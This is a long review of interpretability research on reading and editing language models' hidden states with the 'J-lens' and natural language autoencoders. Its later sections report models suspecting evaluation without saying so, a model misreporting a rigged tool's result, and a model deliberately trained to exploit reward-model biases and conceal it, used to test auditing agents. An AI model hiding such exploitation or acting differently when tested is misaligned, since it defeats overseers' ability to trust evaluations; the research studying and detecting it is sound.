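A model that works in parallel arrives at the state *f* + *k*, which is Paris. Its dot product with the France vector is 1 and with the China vector 0, so a lens shows some "France" even though the model never represented the country. By the formula for the swap, the state contains 2/3 of France and −1/3 of China. Exchanging these amounts subtracts one France vector and adds one China vector:

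$$(f+k) - (f+n) + (c+n) = c+k$$

The model now answers "Beijing", although it never inferred Paris from France. If the rows of the unembedding matrix are related in this way, so are the J-lens vectors at every layer, because each layer's vectors are those rows multiplied by a single matrix.

In this example, swapping Paris for Beijing also gives *c* + *k*. If a model works in parallel, swapping the country and swapping the capital should therefore work equally well at the same layers. If it works in two steps, only the country swap should work at some layers, because the model hasn't computed the capital yet. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two swaps in Sonnet 4.5, using only trials in which the swap succeeded. At the median, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer. Nanda considers the parallel explanation unlikely for Claude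 because of this result.

The result was different on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. When Nanda's team swapped the intermediates of two-hop questions, the answers shifted weakly in the expected direction, but swapping the answers themselves always worked better. Nanda thinks this is because the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related as in the example. There may also be a simpler reason. If a swap extends into the late layers, swapping the answer has an advantage in any model, because it overwrites the answer after the model has computed it. Only swaps limited to the layers before that point can distinguish the two explanations.

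The readings in some smaller models don't show a clear order either. *JLence*, one person's reimplementation of the method, tested a prompt about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. In Gemma-2-9B, "Paris" was the J-lens's top word by layer 25, with "France" just behind it through layer 40. This is consistent with a parallel computation, but also with a two-step one that had finished by layer 25. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" ranked first at layer 6, and "Paris" ranked between second and fourth in the next few layers.

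### Arithmetic steps in order of depth

Arithmetic is a better test because 21 and 49 aren't linked the way France and Paris are. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. It had to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7.

All three numbers were absent from the J-lens readout in roughly the first third of the model, then rose together through the early middle layers. They separated at about 71 percent depth, where 21 reached the top of the list. The number 42 reached the top about 8 percent of the model's depth later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. The gap between 21 and 42 is only two of the study's sampled layers, so its exact size is uncertain.

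Further tests make it less likely that the order is just a quirk of the lens. The researchers patched in activations at different layers, and this changed the computation at the same depths where the J-lens showed each number. Nanda points out that the same bands of layers appear when the directions for the numbers are calculated from average differences between hidden states, without the J-lens.

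### Readings that the model does not use

Sonnet 4.5 does not use everything that the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave it short passages without naming the language, each followed by a question or instruction. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. The table shows one example.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
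| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed in nearly every trial, but its ability to continue the passage and detect the inserted sentence was mostly unaffected. Yet the language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every kind of task. The model therefore seems to use this representation to report and reason about the language, but not to write in it.

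Where the edit was made might explain part of the difference. The swap did not change the passage, so the model could still have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words. It could also have used those words to name the language, but its answer on that task followed the swapped concept.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers edited every position. The model had to continue passages whose lines had a limited width. The researchers replaced any character count in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, and the model still broke its lines at about the same width. But when they asked for the length of a line, the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the answer changed from "F" to "S", although the model never wrote the number. The pattern held across 11 passages.

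The failure to move the line breaks is less informative than it looks, because the J-lens showed no numbers while the model was continuing the text, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. It matters more that the model could break lines correctly without a count in the J-space. As we saw earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the count along a curve, and moving a state along that curve does change where the model breaks the line. The swaps that worked also show that the J-space can hold at least some of the numbers Sonnet computes with, even though all 48 swaps of number words in the earlier test failed.

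Whether a concept that can be read from the middle layers affects the answer can also depend on the position and the layer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. In a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last position, where the model answers. Swapping it for "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across many such questions, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time, but the researchers found that the model did not use the state or country at the last position.

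A failed J-lens swap at the last position would be weak evidence on its own, because J-lens vectors don't work well there. When Zahedi and colleagues tried to make Gemma answer with a different capital by pushing the last position towards it, the J-lens vector didn't work reliably until layer 28, while the token's unembedding row worked from layer 7. The two directions for the same word were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8. The researchers' explanation is that the unembedding row makes the model output the word, while the J-lens vector makes the word available for later computation, which is of little use when the model is about to answer.

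They also found that edits to the named item stop working after a certain layer. In a prompt that asks for the capital of Russia, they replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when they made the replacement at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 on, because later positions had already copied the information needed for the answer. If a lens still shows "Russia" at that position in layer 25, it is showing information that the model no longer uses there.

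### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see what the J-space as a whole contributes, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position throughout a range of layers. For each vector, they took out the state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector rescaled to length 1. They kept any vector whose token was among the unedited model's top ten predictions, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of output word. "Light", "medium" and "heavy" versions covered different ranges of layers.

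Heavy ablation brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero, but most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Those that did change often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still gave plausible but more generic continuations.

The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Even heavy ablation barely affected its performance on five: answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, the ablated Sonnet performed much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. These were two-hop questions, analogies, a simple cipher, summaries, trivia, translation and writing sonnets.

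Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but the format of the answer may matter too. Most of the robust tasks involve choosing or copying an answer, whereas the fragile ones require the model to produce one. Similarly, when Song and colleagues deleted whole layers, the damage was much easier to see if the model had to write out its answers. Trivia questions also fit the proposed division poorly, because they mostly require recalling a fact, and Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere list one-step recall among the tasks that don't depend on the J-space.

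School mathematics problems are an exception to the pattern of formats. The ablation did much less harm when Sonnet wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, although the written solutions were longer. The researchers attribute this to the model being able to write down its intermediate results instead of holding them in the J-space. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, it must compute 21 and 42 internally before it can reach 49. If it writes "21" first, later positions can read that number as an input token, and each remaining step needs only one operation.

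Written reasoning may also be less affected by the ablation because the procedure leaves in place the vectors for the model's top ten predicted tokens. When the model is about to write "42", that token is among the ten, so its vector stays. When the model answers directly, "42" may not be among them, and then the ablation can remove its vector. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the vectors for the intermediate results in both cases, but only at positions where the model isn't about to write them.

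A model may also have an answer before it writes out any steps. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason through questions step by step. Before it had written any reasoning, the correct answer was the top word read from somewhere in its hidden states for 89 to 92 percent of simple recall questions and 39 to 63 percent of those that needed several steps. Plausible wrong answers appeared no more than 5 percent of the time. The exception was puzzles about putting things in order, whose answers appeared only as the model wrote its final steps. Reading an early answer from the hidden states doesn't show that the final answer depends on it.

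When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors from the first third of the workspace region, Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models also described their stream of consciousness in more mechanical language. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The ablated models wrote about other people's experiences in this way too, so the effect isn't specific to how a model represents itself. It is unclear how much of the effect concerns reasoning, because "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58 percent of the places tested, and removing such words' directions could make the model less likely to write them. Nanda raises this problem about experiments in which the model generates text after an edit, because the edit may simply steer it towards or away from certain words.

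### What other models show

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia did the most detailed independent replication, on Qwen 3.6 27B. They had an advance draft of the study but had to create new test questions. They computed the lens from 25 passages. The original study used 1,000 but found that even ten worked nearly as well.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated for both readings and edits |
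| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked highly |
| Naming a chosen item | Weak positive effect of swaps |
| Holding a concept on instruction | Moderate success |
| Two-hop facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold on Qwen. He counts the word-association test as a success despite its low scores, because it accepted only one correct word per question. But the experiments that failed or gave unclear results include three of the best tests of multi-step reasoning. The replication therefore supports the claim that researchers can read and sometimes edit concepts in Qwen's middle layers more strongly than the claim that Qwen reasons through those concepts step by step.

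The team also found that on ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Steering the hidden states away from these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for example, the unedited model explained the pun, but the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. But removing the tokens' directions mostly had no effect. The researchers used six prompts, chosen because the tokens were prominent in them, and Nanda notes that it is hard to rule out that steering merely disrupted the model.

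Results are more mixed in smaller models. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues swapped one item named in the prompt, such as a country or a product, for another. They also replaced the first item's whole hidden state with the one from a prompt about the other item. This replacement usually worked, which shows how much a perfect edit at that position could achieve.

| Task | J-lens swap | Swap along unembedding rows | Whole state replaced |
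|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 73% | 2% | 99% |
| Company behind a product | 45% | 16% | 95% |
| Opposite of a word | at most 7% | at most 7% | 80% |
| French translation | at most 7% | at most 7% | 88% |

Random edits of the same size as the J-lens swap almost never worked. In the last two tasks, the hidden state at the word clearly contained the information required for the answer, but the J-lens couldn't find it. At layer 4, it ranked the word only about 200th at that position. The ranking tended to be worse for words with many meanings, such as "flat". Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts keeps only a word's consistent effects, as the theory by Ostrow and colleagues would also predict. A swap may therefore fail because the lens has the wrong direction, even when the model uses the concept.

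*JLence* covers four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. As in Claude, swapping "France" for "China" changed their answers about capital, language, continent and currency. But in two of them, the swap also affected questions about Germany. In Gemma-2-9B, the preferred answer for Germany's capital changed from Berlin to Beijing, which suggests that the edit moved European countries in general towards China. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer for Germany stayed the same.

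The division between flexible and automatic tasks did not replicate in this project. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" also made the models continue the text in French. Removing 40 directions from the J-space of Gemma-2-9B lowered its reasoning score by 35.6 percent, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8 percent. On automatic tasks, removing random directions did more harm than removing the J-space. However, this experiment removed the same directions on every input, while Anthropic's researchers chose them separately at each position. A test on smaller Qwen models chose directions for each input, and removing them didn't impair reasoning.

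Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated 11 kinds of causal experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B and on two looped models, which run the same layers several times. They conclude that both looped models, despite having only 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters, have a workspace that they use selectively and whose contents researchers can steer. But in one of them, Huginn, swapping the intermediate answers changed the final answers to only 5 of 90 two-hop questions.

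The failed replication in GPT-2, described earlier, gives little evidence about whether what is read in the middle causes the answer. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens, but the test measured how well each lens ranked tokens the model was about to produce, and involved no edits or intermediate steps. The tests of longer phrases by Gong and colleagues are more relevant. They edited intermediate steps in five open models, and these edits redirected the answers far more often than random edits did.

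### Why the results differ

Model size, the simplest explanation, can't account for these results alone. Swaps did work more often in Sonnet and Opus than in the smaller Haiku, and *JLence* found no selectivity in models of up to 9 billion parameters. But two-hop swaps worked very well in Gemma-3-4B-it, which is about a seventh the size of Qwen 3.6 27B. Wang and Reid also report selective use of the J-space in models smaller than some in which *JLence* found none. Size may still matter for harder reasoning.

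The difficulty of the questions explains more. A two-hop test can fail because the question is so easy that the model knows the answer by direct association and skips the intermediate step, or so hard that the model never finds the intermediate answer. Wang and Reid asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Huginn answered "the Euro", and words related to Italy barely appeared in its J-space. Ouro, the other looped model, correctly answered "the Italian lira", and "Italy" became more prominent with each pass through its layers.

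*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B, using books whose authors the model could name. When a prompt asked who wrote a book, the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens 78 percent of the time. When the prompt asked where the book's author had died, the lens ranked the author that highly at most 0.1 percent of the time at the point where the model needed to know who it was. Replacing the hidden state there with the one the model has when it reads the author's name raised accuracy from 27 to 39 percent, so the missing intermediate caused some of the errors. The logit lens may also have missed authors that a J-lens would have found.

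Mistakes and small differences in method matter at least as much as difficulty. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* involved four wrong attempts at computing the lens, all of which gave plausible numbers. One attempt recorded the hidden state before a layer instead of after it, and the result still had a cosine of 0.96 with a published lens. Only comparing the results with that lens revealed the errors. *JLence* passed several numerical checks, but it was written from another person's description of the experiments, without the code for them.

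Even with a correct lens, a swap can fail if the edit is too strong or made in the wrong layers. When Zahedi and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "undue" and swapped in "rural", it answered "urban" only if they edited layers 18 to 20. The page for Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a tool for trying the method on open models, warns that it is easy to make edits too strong in smaller models, and that swaps in them work better across fewer layers. An edit that is too strong could also explain why *JLence* changed the language of the whole continuation.

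An ablation can also fail to remove all of the concept it targets. If a state represents Italy partly through a direction for "Italy" and partly through one for "Italian", removing one direction leaves much of the concept in place. In one experiment, Wang and Reid found no effect when they removed a single direction, but they did find one when they removed ten. In Ouro, an edit also had to be applied on every remaining pass through the layers, because each pass tended to restore the original content.

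### What would settle it

A fair comparison would use the same code and the same kinds of question on several sizes of one model family. Each model should be able to answer the questions correctly without writing out its steps. The intermediate result should also have no direct association with the answer, a condition that multi-step arithmetic meets better than questions about capitals. At each layer and position, researchers could then make three edits: swap the intermediate result, swap the answer, and replace the whole hidden state with one from a problem with a different intermediate result.

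If swapping the intermediate worked at layers where swapping the answer did not, the model would be using the intermediate to compute the answer. If only replacing the whole state worked, the state would matter but the lens would have missed the relevant direction. If none of the edits worked, either the model would not be using anything readable there, or it would have another copy elsewhere. Editing several positions at once could distinguish these two explanations.

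To test selectivity, researchers would apply the same swap, at equal strength and at the same positions, in every task, and include a related concept such as Germany as a control. Outsiders can't do this on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but computing the lens is practical for large open models. Nanda's team computed one for Qwen3.5-397B from four passages in about an hour on eight H200 processors. It gave reasonable readings in a first check. The next test would be whether the model still writes in Spanish after "Spanish" is swapped for "French".

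## Whether hidden states can be translated faithfully into sentences

A lens lists words or short phrases but does not show how they are related. If it lists "Russian", "English" and "user", the model may be representing the user as a Russian speaker writing in English, or it may be predicting a request for a translation. A sentence could distinguish the two, so several teams have trained language models, called verbalisers, to describe hidden states in sentences. But a language model can write a plausible sentence whether or not the hidden state supports it.

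### Training on questions with known answers

To train a verbaliser in the ordinary way, researchers would need hidden states paired with correct descriptions, which nobody has. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, instead uses conversations where researchers already know something about the model's behaviour. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user tells a model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The verbaliser receives a hidden state from the conversation and must say how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer, that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics, follows from the user's instruction.

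In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues added other training tasks, such as predicting the text around a hidden state, and found that more varied training consistently helped. The resulting models, which they call activation oracles, could recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), even when that information did not appear in the input text. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Activation Oracles*, describes a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without using it. To uncover the word, the researchers asked an oracle about the model's hidden states.

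This training covers only things that researchers can arrange or check. That usually excludes whether a model has a hidden goal, so an oracle has to generalise from easier questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes also had a simpler explanation, text inversion, in which the oracle infers the text near the hidden state and paraphrases it without extracting any deeper information. Oracles can do this because most of their training consists of predicting nearby tokens. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data to discourage text inversion, which modestly reduced vague and invented answers.

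The question itself can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could answer yes just because the question makes that plausible. When Fraser-Taliente's team trained its own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent. One oracle, given a hidden state from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

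### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no questions or answers. It consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of a hidden state, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the state.

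The verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace its embedding with the hidden state. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the state came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its own hidden state at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimises

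$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, rescaled to length 1, $z$ is a description written by the verbaliser $V$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average state $\bar h$. If that error is 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70 percent of the variance.

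The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser chooses discrete tokens, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that give closer reconstructions. For example, two descriptions of the same state might give reconstructions with cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to it. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2(1 − cosine), so the errors are 0.2 and 0.6, and training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

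Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer state in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore gave it and the reconstructor a warm start on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would be using to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the hidden state at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the summary. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the hidden states, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

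The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the input and let the reconstructor process it again. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style seem to have prevented this. Paraphrasing the final descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they could not reproduce all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

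### Russian replies and a false calculator

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

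The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Because the training data exists independently of the verbaliser's output, this is good evidence that the descriptions can lead researchers to a real problem, though it doesn't verify every sentence in them.

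In another case, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active before the tool was used, and that the earlier answer influenced the model's response more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy there rather than planned to deceive.

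### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and changes its behaviour. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They chose 50 tokens at random from each response and counted the response as suspicious if a grading model found a reference to being tested in the description of any of those tokens.

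By this measure, the rate of suspicion exceeded 5 percent on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1 percent on conversations from real use of claude.ai.

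The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a response counts as suspicious if any one of its 50 descriptions refers to testing. If each description had an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false reference to testing, about 22 percent of responses ($1 - 0.995^{50}$) would count as suspicious. The low rate in real use shows that false references aren't that common in general, but they may be more common on text that looks like a test. The method can also miss suspicion. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly expressed suspicion. The randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant part of a long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

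The researchers checked the measure by changing things that should affect the model's suspicion. The measure rose when they steered the hidden states towards awareness of being evaluated and fell when they steered them away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on each of the 11 evaluations tested. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The results therefore support using the measure to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but they don't show that the model believed it was being tested in 26 percent of cases.

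### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

A model with a planted motive allows a stricter test, because the researchers already know the motive. Anthropic's team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The documents described 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents said that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher.

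An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find out why the model behaved strangely. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned about the biases it was exploiting, not just list its odd behaviors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

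Even the better agents usually failed. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study quickly, and the autoencoder gave no additional benefit. The improvement still matters because real auditors may not know which training data to search. Results also depended on the layer. Text from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases, while text from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not their common cause.

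It is less clear that the successful agents were reading the motive from the hidden states. The researchers made the verbaliser from the misaligned model itself, so its weights contained information about the invented study. A small cue in the hidden state, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, could have been enough for it to generate the rest. This may still help an auditor find information stored in the model. But as a test of translation, it doesn't distinguish what the hidden state contained from what the verbaliser added.

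### Identifying a state without describing it

Many details in the descriptions are false. Given the couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser referred to a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check claims about the input and found that a substantial share were false. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

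Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this, because rebuilding a state requires only a text that identifies it, not one that explains what it does. In their example, the first part of a description lists words the state occurs with, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part describes the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the state. If so, we could delete the second part, or replace it with a false account of the state's purpose, without changing the score much.

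Identifying a hidden state from its description is also much easier than it sounds. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a similar method, which Chalnev developed independently, for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. When Chalnev turned each description back into a vector, the closest of 1,000 hidden states was the original 95.7 percent of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, far less than a description of 128 tokens can contain. In one example, Alice was giving apples to Bob, but the description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Such a description could be specific enough to pick out the right state even though the name and the objects are wrong.

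Chalnev also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the original states. These are the results at the last token.

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
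| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding text in other languages to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5 percent. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe always found the first digit of the answer, but none of the 50 descriptions gave the complete answer. The probes have an advantage because researchers train each one for a single question, whereas the verbaliser has to select what to include. Even so, the descriptions left out information that was easy to read from the state.

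Chalnev raises a further problem with verbalising hidden states when the model is doing mathematics. If a verbaliser can work out the original sum from the hidden state, it can solve the sum itself and put the answer in its description. A correct answer would then not show whether the model had reached it at that layer.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying a hidden state and describing it truthfully, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the verbaliser's description and alternative descriptions into vectors, which were compared with the true hidden state. The original description's vector was closer than the alternative's in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It was closer in only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies in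 which one claim was false, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", and the 95 percent confidence interval included the 50 percent expected by chance.

The geometry explains how a false claim can cost so little. The reconstruction is normally about 22 degrees away from the true state, and changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. For angles this small, we can approximate the new error as the long side of a right triangle:

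$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error rises by only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the measured average for copies with one false claim. Using a description of another conversation raises it by almost 24 degrees. Training therefore puts strong pressure on descriptions to get the general subject right, but very little on any single detail.

The comparison assumes that the verbaliser's original claims were true. If some were already false, Denamganaï was comparing one false claim with another. If four-fifths were false, a perfect judge that always recognised the true claims and guessed on the rest would choose the original claim in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, of the comparisons. The reconstructor may therefore recognise true claims better than the result suggests, but only if the verbaliser's descriptions are correspondingly less accurate.

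Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model by changing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. By this test, the reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent of the claims. This is a lower bound, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the state only 28 percent of the time. Probes also had trouble recovering specific facts from these states, so many of the details were probably not there, and the verbaliser filled the gaps with plausible details.

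### Evidence that the descriptions follow the state

Verbalisers can describe vectors that didn't come from any text, which suggests that they don't mostly work out the input and elaborate on it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made such vectors by arithmetic. For example, one can get "queen" by taking the hidden state for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman". Across four models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions contained the expected word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. In analogies where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the target, the description of the combined vector still mentioned it 77 to 82 percent of the time, so the result wasn't just due to the target being a common association of one of the added words.

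*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test closer to auditing, using 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever using it. Verbalisers trained on the original models were applied unchanged, and the secret word appeared in their descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Because the word was never in the text, a verbaliser could not have found it by reconstructing the text alone.

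The verbaliser could still have guessed the word from the hints, as a human player would. An experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues makes this less likely. They subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message, where there were no hints yet. So descriptions can reflect a difference between two models that isn't visible in the models' input. But each secret was a single word implanted deliberately, and naming it is much easier than explaining why a model made a decision.

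Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't reliably report. They asked Qwen3-8B when a piece of prose was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. A description that loses information would make the answers less accurate. However, the three properties are facts about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

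They also tested whether descriptions of hidden states can show why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran the model again to see whether the mark had influenced its answer. A judge had to determine this from a description of the hidden state at the last mark. Performance did not improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, nor did changes to the method help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even a perfectly faithful description could not show whether the mark had influenced the answer, and researchers would have to run the model with and without it.

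### Checking and correcting descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They compared claims at the last token of a text with descriptions of the tokens just before it, and found that recurring claims were more often true. The filter is useful, but neighbouring states come from nearly the same text and go through the same verbaliser, which could repeat a wrong guess. The test also covered only claims about the input, and nobody has shown that repetition makes claims about a model's motives more reliable.

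Another check is to delete a claim and see how much worse the reconstructor does. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting a false claim on the right theme also hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help the reconstruction by being close to the subject, and that true claims help more only because they tend to be closer.

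Causal edits test whether a description is connected to the model's behaviour. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried an edit that did not name the new answer. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. In the description of a hidden state near the end of the formula, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and, as with the rhyme, added the resulting difference to the state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect.

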